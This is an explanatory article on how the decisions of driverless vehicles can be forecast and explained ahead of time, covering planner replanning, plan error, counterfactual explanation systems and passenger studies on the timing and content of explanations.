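# Predicting and Explaining the Decisions of Driverless Vehicles in Advance

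## What a driverless vehicle decides, and what knowing it in advance means

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does all the steering, braking, accelerating and signalling, with no human driver at the wheel. Such vehicles already carry passengers on public roads. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The driving policy is the part of the software that decides how the vehicle moves, based on what it senses. Passengers, pedestrians, developers and regulators all have reasons to want to know in advance what the policy will do and why. The usual terms for these are predictability and explainability, and each has more than one meaning.

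A vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h towards a crosswalk 25 metres ahead, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb, facing the road. At a gentle braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 17 metres to stop. The software therefore has a little under one second to decide on a gentle stop. After that, the vehicle would have to brake harder to stop before the crosswalk.

### From the sensors to the brakes

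In a modular system, separate pieces of software handle each step of driving and pass their results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw readings. A localisation module compares these with a stored map to find the vehicle's position, so the software can have a crosswalk's location before any camera detects the stripes. Perception turns the readings into objects. For example, it may draw a box around a figure, label it "pedestrian", and record that it is half a metre from the road with a speed of zero. Prediction then forecasts what that figure will do over the next several seconds. According to *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019), the forecast may be a whole path, a simple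 motion such as speeding up, or an intent such as crossing the street.

Planning has three layers. A mission planner has already chosen the roads. A behaviour planner picks a discrete action, here "stop before the crosswalk", and a local planner computes a smooth path for the next few seconds, with a speed at every moment. This path and its speeds are called the planned trajectory, and the number of seconds it covers is the planning horizon. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure, and the cycle repeats many times a second with new sensor readings.

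This design makes it easier to know the decision early because it produces readable intermediate results. An engineer with access to them can find the pedestrian, the forecast "will cross" and the action "stop" before the brakes engage, and together these entries give a reason for the decision. However, a behaviour planner can choose a manoeuvre that the local planner, which works under tighter constraints, cannot carry out, so "stop" in one module does not guarantee a stopping trajectory in the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe other problems between modules, such as perception modules optimised for detection scores that have little bearing on planning, and forecasts that the planner cannot use. Engineers also have to write code for each odd situation on the road, and there is no end to these situations, which Nebot and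 Berrio Perez call the long-tail problem.

An end-to-end system handles the same crosswalk with one trained neural network, or with several that engineers train together. It takes in camera images and the route, and outputs steering and acceleration or a planned trajectory. Nobody wrote a rule about pedestrians at kerbs. In the two-stage training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the network first learns to copy human drivers, many of whom slowed for people at crosswalks. It then practises rare and dangerous situations, partly in simulation, and is rewarded for keeping safety margins and driving smoothly. A driving policy whose behaviour comes mainly from such training is a learned policy. At the crosswalk the vehicle brakes because the network, given these pixels, outputs braking. Which pixels mattered is a separate research question. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making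 for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the difficulty of interpreting these decisions mainly to very deep networks with non-linear decision boundaries. The boundary between scenes that lead to braking and scenes that don't can be too irregular to describe briefly.

Tesla made the change in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

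The two designs can be combined. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in the same article that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, in which the error in the final driving decision adjusts every part of the network, and that a network with modules can still be trained this way. Guan and colleagues define the term similarly. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system in Waymo's own fleet. One component fuses the sensor data into objects, another interprets unusual scenes with a model trained on images and text, and a decoder uses the output of both to generate trajectories. All the parts are trained together, but the objects stay explicit so that other software can check the result. At the crosswalk, an engineer could confirm that the pedestrian is among the objects, but this would not show whether the decoder braked because of that entry or because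 of something in the learned numerical codes passed along with it.

Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end learning. Waymo maintains that it is hard to understand how purely end-to-end systems reach a decision. Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of such systems, and adds that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo's head start. Nebot and Berrio Perez see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy, while *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) still finds classical modular systems in most deployments, with hybrids emerging. Some of that disagreement must come from people using "end-to-end" to mean different things. They disagree much less about interpretability. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) credits end-to-end systems with simplicity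 but identifies their lack of interpretability as a significant problem, and Elluswamy concedes much the same in his remark about debugging.

### Who predicts what, and how far ahead

Figalova, He and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Safety and Predictability of Human/AV Interactions*, define predictability as the property of a system or situation that allows humans or automated systems to determine how other humans or systems will behave. That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify who does the determining, what exactly they determine, or how long beforehand. Someone who calls a driverless vehicle "predictable" has usually assumed answers to these questions without stating them, and two people who assume different answers will misunderstand each other.

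People have different information for predicting what a driverless vehicle will do. Figalova and colleagues distinguish the view from inside the vehicle from the view outside it. A pedestrian at the kerb can judge only from the vehicle's motion and from habits formed around human drivers, which may not transfer. A passenger sees the same road, but also remembers earlier rides, can read whatever appears on a screen, and knows the destination. The destination matters because, as Guan and colleagues note, the same camera view can call for different actions depending on whether the vehicle is going straight on or turning. An engineer can read the planned trajectory, rerun the software on recorded data or alter the scene in a simulator. A regulator usually sees the manufacturer's evidence about many crosswalks rather than any particular one.

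A forecast can be about the manoeuvre, the exact trajectory, or whether the vehicle will obey a rule. Suppose the vehicle does stop. It might start braking gently after 0.9 seconds, or hold its speed for two seconds and then brake twice as hard. Both trajectories end at the same spot, so a forecast that it will stop is right either way. But three seconds in, the two are more than two metres apart, so someone who correctly forecasts the manoeuvre could still be badly wrong about the exact trajectory. The rule "The vehicle will not enter the crosswalk while a person is on it" holds for both trajectories and countless others, including some in which the vehicle drives through before the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. Someone could therefore be certain that the vehicle will obey the rule without knowing whether it will wait.

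*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats the predictability of AI as a range, from one use of one system to the direction of the whole field. Driving needs a narrower range. A few seconds before the vehicle reaches a crosswalk, the scene already exists, and a prediction only has to cover what the vehicle will do in it. Before deployment, no one can forecast what the vehicle will do with a particular pedestrian on a particular evening, so any claim has to be about a class of situations.

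Engineers mark out that class with the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which they designed the system. The definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE, and *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, repeats it. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The domain sets the scenes for which a forecast has to hold, but doesn't predict what the vehicle will do in them. A forecast also has to cover what the vehicle does at the domain's limits. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers must show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If dusk falls before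 a daylight-only vehicle gets to the crosswalk, the forecast has to cover how it leaves the road or hands over control, as well as whether it yields to the pedestrian.

Before a driverless vehicle is deployed, regulators want to know whether it will obey traffic rules. UN News (2026) reports that a new UN regulation will require manufacturers to show this through simulation, track testing and trials on real roads. A notice from the United Nations (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and that it will be considered adopted unless objections stop it within six months. The evidence covers rule-following across a whole domain, so it could fully satisfy an official and still leave a person at the kerb guessing what the vehicle will do in the next two seconds.

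### Explanations before, during and after

Explanations also differ by when they arrive. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), a paper on systems that explain themselves, defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given purpose. The paper then sorts explanations by comparing the time of the explanation, $t_E$, with the time of the thing it explains, $t_X$. An explanation comes in advance if $t_E < t_X$, simultaneously if $t_E = t_X$, and after the fact if $t_E > t_X$.

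At the crosswalk, the passenger's screen could show "slowing for a pedestrian ahead" before the vehicle brakes, as it brakes, or after it has stopped. Only the early message gives the passenger a chance to brace or object, and only it can be easily checked, by watching whether the vehicle then slows.

Applying the formula to driving requires deciding what counts as the event. Leue and colleagues give the example of Alice, a passenger whose vehicle is about to leave her usual route because of construction work. The traffic management system tells her this before the vehicle turns off, but after it has worked out that the other route is faster. The same message is therefore an advance explanation of the manoeuvre and an after-the-fact explanation of the decision. Passengers and pedestrians are concerned with the manoeuvre, so it is sensible to set $t_X$ at the moment it begins. An advance explanation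 is then a reason that someone receives before the manoeuvre begins, and an after-the-fact explanation is a reason given once it has begun or ended. Almost no explanation is strictly simultaneous under this definition, because a sentence takes a second or two to read, and a passenger will take in a message that appears as braking starts only after the manoeuvre has begun.

Leue and colleagues use "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" for explanations given before and after the vehicle acts. In machine learning, "ante-hoc" also commonly describes models designed to be interpretable from the start, and "post-hoc" then describes methods applied to a finished model. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's method is ante-hoc in this second sense, since it adds terms to the training objective that reward interpretability. A vehicle with such a model could still give its passenger no reason for a stop until long afterwards,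 while an analysis tool applied to an opaque network might produce its explanation before the brakes engage.

A reason given in advance can also be false. This is a concern for vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and produce both text and a trajectory. Leue and colleagues tighten their definition so that only provably correct information counts as an explanation. By that standard, "slowing for a pedestrian" explains nothing if the network was reacting to the painted stripes. The standard is hard to meet because the explanation must follow from a provably correct model of the system, which engineers rarely have for a large learned policy.

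### Prediction without reasons, reasons without prediction

Someone who can explain a vehicle's decisions can't necessarily predict them, and vice versa. Four imaginary vehicles at the crosswalk illustrate this.

A slow shuttle follows one written rule, which is to stop whenever a person stands within a metre of the kerb, and it announces each stop before braking. Regular passengers know what it will do and why. Passengers can predict a car just as well if it runs a learned policy that has braked for a waiting pedestrian on every one of several thousand passes. But if nobody has found out whether the network responds to the person, the crossing stripes or the warning sign, nobody can tell what the car will do after a road crew resurfaces the street and the stripes are gone. The car is predictable but unexplained, and because the predictions rest only on its past behaviour, passengers can't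 tell in advance where they will fail.

A different car estimates the probability that the pedestrian will cross and yields when the estimate reaches 0.50. Today the estimate was 0.48, so it drove on. Its log records the estimate and the threshold, which fully and correctly explain the decision. The pedestrian still could not have predicted it, because she had no access to the estimate and the car had stopped for her yesterday when she stood in the same place. An engineer reading the estimate live could have predicted the decision a moment ahead. The last car sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't, and neither its log nor any later analysis connects the difference to anything in the scene, so its decisions are neither predictable nor explained.

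### Determinism

A driving policy is deterministic if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. A trained network with fixed weights has this property unless some step is random, for instance if the software picks its trajectory at random from several candidates. A deterministic policy is not necessarily predictable, though people sometimes assume it is.

If a vehicle's policy is deterministic, an engineer can record the sensor readings at a crosswalk, feed them back in and get the same braking again. This is very useful for finding faults, but it only reproduces a decision the vehicle has already made. To forecast the braking, she would need to know the readings before the sensors took them, down to the glare on a wet road, and run the network on them in time. The pedestrian has neither the readings nor the network. Small errors in the guessed readings may also change the forecast.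 If the estimate is 0.48 and the threshold is 0.50, a shadow or a half-step to the left could turn a pass into a stop, even though the software has no randomness.

A perfect forecast of the exact trajectory requires determinism, because no amount of information reveals the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet. Coarser forecasts don't require it. *ProDrive* (2026) contrasts planners that compute a single trajectory with VADv2, a planner that produces a probability distribution over actions. A planner of the latter type is still deterministic if it always takes the most probable action. But suppose it draws its action at random, and 99 per cent of the probability at the crosswalk lies on trajectories that stop before the stripes, some sooner and some later. Nobody can predict the exact trajectory, but anybody can predict that the vehicle will stop and be wrong only about one time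 in a hundred. For the person at the kerb, this random planner is much easier to predict than a deterministic one that stops on half of the occasions that look the same to her.

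## The vehicle's own plan, and explanations given before a manoeuvre

The trajectory planned by a driverless vehicle's own software is the most detailed forecast of what the vehicle will do next. The vehicle follows only the first part of each trajectory before the software replaces it with a new one, so the rest of the forecast may change.

### Repeated replanning

Suppose that the planning horizon is five seconds and that the planner computes a new trajectory every tenth of a second. The control software follows the first trajectory for a tenth of a second. By then new sensor readings have arrived, so the planner discards the remaining 4.9 seconds and computes a new trajectory from the vehicle's current position, ending 5.1 seconds after the start. The vehicle therefore drives about 2 per cent of each plan, and the planner produces 6,000 plans during a ten-minute trip.

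The planner computes a five-second trajectory but uses only the first tenth of a second before planning again. It needs the later part to check that the first part leads somewhere safe. A vehicle at 30 km/h, for example, needs about four seconds to stop gently, so a planner that looked only a tenth of a second ahead would not start braking until it was too late. The planner may choose a different later part each time it replans.

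When the scene develops as the prediction module forecast, successive plans are nearly identical, and the discarded part of each accurately describes what the vehicle goes on to do. Plans change when a road user does something unexpected, or when the sensors pick up a cyclist who was behind a parked van. When the planner scores stopping and driving on almost equally, the plan can also switch back and forth between them even though almost nothing outside has changed.

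### The error of a plan

An engineer can find out how good a forecast the plan was by recording it and waiting. Let $\hat{p}(t+3 \mid t)$ be the position that the planner chose at time $t$ for three seconds later, and let $p(t+3)$ be the position that the vehicle actually reached. The error of the plan is the distance between the two:

$$e_3(t) = \lVert \hat{p}(t+3 \mid t) - p(t+3) \rVert$$

The vehicle is again travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, 25 metres from the crosswalk. At time zero the prediction module forecasts that the pedestrian will wait, so the planner holds the speed constant. Under this plan, the vehicle would reach the edge of the crosswalk after three seconds. Half a second later the pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the next plan brakes at 2 metres per second squared. By then the vehicle has covered 4.2 metres. In the remaining 2.5 seconds it covers $8.33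 \times 2.5 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2.5^2 = 14.6$ metres, so it reaches 18.8 metres instead of 25. The first plan overestimated the distance travelled by about 6.3 metres, more than the length of a car.

| Plan computed at | Planned position three seconds later | Position reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 25.0 m | 18.8 m | 6.3 m |
| 0.4 s | 28.3 m | 19.9 m | 8.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 20.2 m | 20.2 m | 0.0 m |

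The plan computed a tenth of a second before the pedestrian moved has the largest error, and the next plan has no error, assuming the brakes work exactly as commanded. An average over a whole trip is therefore misleading. If 99 plans out of 100 are wrong by 10 centimetres and one is wrong by 8.4 metres, the mean error is only 18 centimetres. The large errors come just before the vehicle changes its manoeuvre, when passengers and pedestrians most need the forecast. So it makes sense to report the errors at those moments separately, and to count how often the planner dropped a manoeuvre it had already chosen.

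A plan can have a large error even when the planner made no mistake. Driving on was reasonable while the pedestrian stood still. An engineer can find the source of the error by rerunning the planner on the recording with the pedestrian's true path instead of the forecast. If the planner now brakes from the start, the error came from predicting the pedestrian, and if it still drives on, the problem is in the planner. The person who relied on the plan was wrong by 6.3 metres in either case.

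### From a plan to a reason

A planned trajectory can show that the vehicle is about to brake, but not why. To explain a manoeuvre in advance, software has to detect the coming decision early, work out what the vehicle could do instead, and state why the chosen manoeuvre is better. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a system that does this for ships supervised by a human officer. The same procedure could work for any planner that chooses between candidate trajectories by adding up penalties for each one.

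The ship's planner makes each candidate manoeuvre by changing the speed and course that the autopilot would otherwise follow. It then adds up seven penalties for each candidate, including those for risking a collision, breaking the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and deviating from the autopilot's speed and course. It picks the candidate with the lowest total, the ship follows it for five seconds, and the planner runs again.

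To explain a manoeuvre before it begins, the system runs this loop in simulation. It advances the ship and the surrounding vessels by five seconds, reruns the planner, and repeats until the planner departs from the autopilot's speed or course, which is the next decision. It also stops if it reaches a time limit, beyond which the predicted positions are too unreliable.

The system then needs something to compare the manoeuvre with. Jose and colleagues draw on research in the social sciences which suggests that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Their system therefore makes two comparisons. One is with the original route, and the other is with the cheapest candidate of a type that a navigator might have in mind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. For each alternative $\tau'$, it looks for the cost $f$ on which the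 chosen trajectory $\tau^*$ has the largest advantage in the situation $S$:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_{f}\,[\,f(S,\tau') - f(S,\tau^*)\,]$$

Finally, it converts this cost into something a navigator can picture, such as the closest distance between two vessels, and inserts it into a sentence template.

In the same calculation at the crosswalk, suppose stopping gets 1 penalty point for collision risk, 3 for delay and 1 for discomfort, 5 in total. Driving on gets 9, all for collision risk. The planner chooses to stop, and the largest advantage of stopping is that it gets 8 fewer points for collision risk. The passenger would hear something like "Slowing down in two seconds, because driving on would pass too close to a pedestrian." The message leaves out the delay because it counts in favour of driving on.

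This keeps the message short but leaves out how close the decision was. If the collision risk of driving on had been 5.1 instead of 9, the planner would still have chosen to stop, and the passenger would have heard the same sentence. But the planner is much more likely to cancel a stop when the margin is 0.1 than when it is 4. A passenger who wants to know whether the vehicle will stop would need the margin as well as the reason.

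Jose and colleagues tested the system with four experienced deck officers. Each officer watched four simulated encounters, with one or several other vessels, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre or take over. They accepted 12 of the 16 manoeuvres. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, in which two vessels approached head-on. The officers wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules.

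The officers found the comparisons useful for understanding the system's objectives, but they were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the trajectory on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that the explanations improved decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the officers may have liked the system partly because it was new.

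The test was also easy because the planner knew exactly where the other vessels were, and they all moved in straight lines. Under these conditions the simulation is nearly always right, so the planner rarely needs to withdraw a manoeuvre after the system has explained it. The officers could also pause and rewind the video. A car among pedestrians would have less time and much less accurate forecasts.

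### Counterfactual explanations from a car's planner

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have extracted similar explanations from the planner of a simulated car. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes their system, XAVI, which explains the decisions of a planner called IGP2. IGP2 first estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading, then simulates many possible futures. In each one, it samples a destination and a path for every other vehicle, tries a sequence of manoeuvres such as "change left" followed by "continue", and scores the result for travel time, comfort and collisions. It collects the scores in a search tree, and the car follows the sequence that scores best.

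Because the tree also contains the sequences that IGP2 rejected, XAVI can look up what would probably have happened if the car had done something else. In one scenario another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car moves to the left lane. A passenger asks why it didn't go straight. If $\omega_F$ is the chosen sequence, $\omega_{CF}$ is the sequence in the passenger's question, and $\mathbf{R}$ is the list of scores, XAVI computes

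$$\Delta \mathbf{R} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R} \mid \omega_F] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R} \mid \omega_{CF}]$$

and reports the score that changes most, which here is travel time. It then looks for a cause among the other vehicles. For every path that a vehicle might take, XAVI calculates how much the car's choice of manoeuvres would change if that path were certain. If the choice stays the same whatever a vehicle does, XAVI leaves that vehicle out. Otherwise it names the path that changes the choice least, since this is the path that the plan already assumes. The passenger learns that going straight would probably have been slower, because the other vehicle was probably about to move right and turn off.

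Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI in two scenarios, running each ten times with slightly different starting positions and speeds, and compared its output with the explanations that IGP2's designers had written. XAVI found the main causes, and also found that going straight could have ended in a collision when the two vehicles started close together. But it gave the same cause for the collision as for the slower journey, because it can describe other vehicles only in terms of whole manoeuvres. It would have been more useful to attribute the slower journey to the other vehicle braking for a turn, and the collision to it cutting in suddenly. The tests involved no passengers, and the researchers have no formal proof that XAVI's explanations are always faithful to the planner.

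They call the method post hoc, but it can run as soon as the decision is made, so the passenger could get the same explanation before the car changes lanes. The wider project does not yet aim to do this. The University of Edinburgh (2024) describes it as a way for people to ask about manoeuvres that the vehicle has already carried out. An explanation given in advance would cover a single run of the planner, and the next run might choose differently. It would still be useful, because it would identify the vehicle that the plan depends on. A passenger who knows that the lane change depends on the car ahead turning right can watch that car, and has a good idea of what will happen if it goes straight instead.

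XAVI works only with a planner that has a readable search tree. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CEMA, a method that needs only a model that can simulate how the traffic might develop. CEMA goes back to a moment before the manoeuvre, simulates many possible futures from there, and records whether the car makes the manoeuvre in each. It then fits a simple statistical model that predicts the manoeuvre from what the other vehicles do. If the car changes lanes in most of the futures in which the vehicle ahead slows down, and in few of the others, CEMA ranks the slowing vehicle high as a cause. To explain the car's purpose, CEMA compares the car's average scores in the futures with and without the manoeuvre.

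CEMA starts its simulations in the past only because the manoeuvre has already happened. For a coming manoeuvre, they could start from the present. The share of simulated futures in which the car doesn't make the manoeuvre would also give an estimate of how likely the planner is to withdraw it. The estimate would depend on the quality of the simulation, although CEMA still identified the right causes when researchers made its predictive model less accurate. In a user study, people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as those written by other people, and the explanations increased trust.

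### When passengers hear the explanation

Most experiments with passengers have asked whether explanations increase trust. Du, Haspiel and colleagues, in *Look who's talking now* (2019), tested whether the timing matters. They put 32 people, with an average age of 27, in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan. It consisted of a stationary car in front of projected road scenes, and the simulated vehicle did all the driving. Every participant took four drives of six to eight minutes, in an order that varied between participants:

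- On one drive the vehicle gave no explanations.
- On another, a voice explained each unexpected action seven seconds before it happened.
- On another, the voice gave the explanation within one second after the action.
- On the remaining drive, the voice explained the coming action and seven seconds later asked for permission. If the participant refused, the vehicle didn't act.

Each drive had three unexpected events: a problem with other traffic, an encounter with a police vehicle and a change of route. A typical early message was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." After each drive, participants filled in questionnaires about trust, preference, anxiety and mental workload.

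Trust ratings were significantly higher when the explanation came before the action than with no explanation (p = 0.013), a late explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). When Du and colleagues averaged the drives with early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than without any explanation (p = 0.482). Participants also ranked the four drives by trust, placing early explanations and requests for permission above late explanations and no explanation. Neither anxiety (p = 0.666) nor workload (p = 0.09) differed significantly between the conditions.

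Participants preferred the vehicle that explained itself early to the one that gave no explanation and to the one that asked for permission. Du and colleagues conclude that people also prefer early explanations to late ones, but they don't report a significant difference between those two. Participants rated the vehicle that asked for permission as less intelligent than the one that announced what it would do.

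In the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers*, the researcher Lionel Robert says that explanations promote trust "only if they are given before the car takes actions". That is a strong conclusion to draw from 32 mostly young people in a simulator. The events also differed between the drives. Participants met a swerving vehicle on the drive without explanations and an oversized one on the drive with early explanations, so the events could explain part of the difference in trust. Earlier research is consistent with his claim, though. In the studies that Du and colleagues review, explanations before an action tended to improve attitudes to the vehicle, while a 2018 experiment by Körber and others found no significant gain in trust from explanations given afterwards.

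The seven seconds of notice is a bigger problem, because it is longer than the planning horizon in the example above and a vehicle at 30 km/h covers 58 metres in that time. The experimenters could give that much notice because they had scripted the events. A real vehicle could also give it for a route change or a truck blocking the lane ahead, but not for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 20 metres away.

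Early messages are also more likely to turn out false. Suppose that in each second before a manoeuvre there is a 5 per cent chance that the planner withdraws it. A message one second ahead would then be wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a message seven seconds ahead about 30 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.95^7$). In the Michigan experiment the vehicle always did what the voice had announced, unless the participant refused, so it didn't test how much trust passengers would lose after a few false announcements. A developer could measure the withdrawal rate from recorded plans and use it to decide how far ahead to announce each type of manoeuvre.

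### What the explanation contains

An announcement can tell people what the vehicle is about to do, why it will do it, or both. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested these options on 64 students in a Stanford University simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, and the car braked automatically when a hazard appeared. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call "how" information. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", which is "why" information. A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

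Students who heard a reason were more accepting of the system. Those who heard only the reason felt best, and those who heard both the reason and the action felt worst. But the students who heard both drove most safely, going over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". This was the only one of six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, that differed significantly between the groups.

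Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. They also suggest that the combined message was too much to process while driving. The experiment measured neither effect directly, and both would matter less in a driverless vehicle, where nobody has to steer. The early messages in the Michigan experiment contained both the reason and the action, and passengers did not report a higher workload.

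The success of "Obstacle ahead" may not carry over to driverless vehicles either. Braking was the only thing the Stanford car did by itself, so the students could work out the action from the reason. A driverless vehicle might respond to an obstacle by stopping, changing lanes or taking another road, so its passengers would need to hear the action as well as the reason for the message to help them predict what it will do.

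It is less clear how much detail a message should have. The CEMA paper cites a study by Zhang and others in which explanations such as "lane change" or "turn" had little effect on drivers' trust, and concludes that people need finer information, such as relative positions or acceleration. But the XAVI paper notes that its explanations become harder to understand as more causes and effects are added. Detail also makes mistakes easier to notice. A passenger who hears "stopping for a cyclist" can see if there is no cyclist, but would find it hard to contradict "stopping for a hazard". *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes a laboratory study of 39 people, designed to vary both the level of detail and the accuracy of the vehicle's perception.

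Vehicles can also avoid excessive messages by explaining only what passengers don't expect. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car whose passenger can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. A language model compares the request with what the car does. If the passenger asks for speed and the car slows for a red light, another language model writes an explanation. The request identifies the alternative the passenger had in mind, so it doesn't have to be chosen by hand as it was in the ship study.

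But in this system a neural network chooses the car's speed, and a separate language model writes the explanations. The language model receives only the traffic situation, the request and the chosen action, so it can give a sensible reason for slowing down without any information about what made the network slow down. Driving models that write out reasons before they act raise the same doubt, because the written reasons may not be what determines the action.

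### Trust and the ability to forecast

These experiments mainly measured passengers' attitudes, so they don't establish that explanations help passengers understand the vehicle. Du and colleagues measured only attitudes. Their trust questionnaire has an item about how predictable the vehicle is, but a participant can give a high score without being able to predict anything. Koo and colleagues measured attitudes and the students' own driving, and Omeiza measured how the level of detail affected perceived safety. Trust and the sense of understanding can also change separately. In Körber's experiment, late explanations improved people's sense that they understood the system but did not significantly increase their trust.

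Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, did test forecasting, but not with people. In their system, AXIS, a language model queries a driving simulator about what would happen if, for example, a certain vehicle turned or were not there. After up to ten rounds, it generates an explanation. The researchers used five language models to generate explanations in ten traffic scenarios. A different language model, standing in for the passenger, then used each explanation to pick the vehicle's goal and its next action, each from four options.

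Without any explanation, the reader picked the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right action 53 per cent of the time. With explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote using the simulator, it scored 73 per cent on each. The standard error is about ten percentage points, so the improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. With simulator-based explanations from another model, DeepSeek-R1, the reader scored 50 per cent on each, no better than without an explanation.

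The same reader also graded the explanations, but its grades were a poor guide to how much the explanations improved forecasts. It gave DeepSeek-R1's explanations 4.0 out of 5 for correctness and 3.4 for preference, and GPT-4.1's 3.2 and 2.5, yet GPT-4.1's explanations led to much better forecasts. If people behave similarly, a developer who picks the explanations that passengers like best could leave them less able to predict what the vehicle will do.

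When a smaller model, Llama, wrote explanations without access to the simulator, the reader's accuracy on the next action fell from 53 per cent with no explanation to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With the simulator, Llama's explanations raised accuracy to 64 per cent. The explanations written without the simulator received grades similar to GPT-4.1's, so the grades did not reflect the drop in accuracy. The reader, a language model, may not interpret explanations as a passenger would, and Gyevnár and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

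Researchers can test people's performance, and Omeiza included a quiz in a study with 101 participants. But a test with passengers must not give away the answer. Someone who has just heard "Slowing down" can predict that the vehicle will slow down without understanding anything about the vehicle. An experimenter could let passengers ride with explanations for a while, switch the explanations off, stop the simulator just before a new manoeuvre, and ask what the vehicle will do. If they did better than passengers who had only watched the vehicle drive, the explanations would have improved their understanding as well as their trust.

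## How other road users anticipate a driverless vehicle

People outside a driverless vehicle cannot see its planned trajectory or hear the explanations given to passengers, so they have to predict what it will do mainly from how it moves. *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) lists the cues that pedestrians use. They look for crosswalks and traffic lights, notice whether a vehicle is accelerating, braking or holding its speed, and judge the gaps between vehicles and the time until one would reach them. Drivers also use a car's position and traffic conventions. A car that slows and drifts towards the edge of its lane is probably about to turn, and one facing a red light will probably wait.

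*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications, identifies motion as the most important of these cues for pedestrians. In early trials, researchers hid the driver of an ordinary car so that it seemed to drive itself, and pedestrians largely interpreted its motion as they would any other car's. But pedestrians lost the eye contact and gestures that people often use to settle who goes first.

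### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The paper studies robots that reach for objects, but the definitions fit anything that moves towards a goal, including a car.

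The formulas come from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that observers expect efficient motion, and they represent inefficiency by a cost $C[\xi]$ for each trajectory $\xi$, such as its length. An observer who knows that the robot is going from a start $S$ to a goal $G$ expects the cheapest trajectory between them:

$$I_P(G) = \arg\min_{\xi \in \Xi_{S \to G}} C[\xi]$$

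The predictability score of a trajectory is $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so it falls as the cost rises.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has seen the trajectory only up to some point $Q$. She can ask how much of a detour this motion would be for each possible goal. If $V_G(X)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $X$ to $G$, the probability of each goal is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \exp\big(-(C[\xi_{S \to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S))\big)\,P(G)$$

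The inner bracket is the extra cost of reaching $G$ by way of the observed motion, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, with a weight $f(t)$ that is larger for early moments:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

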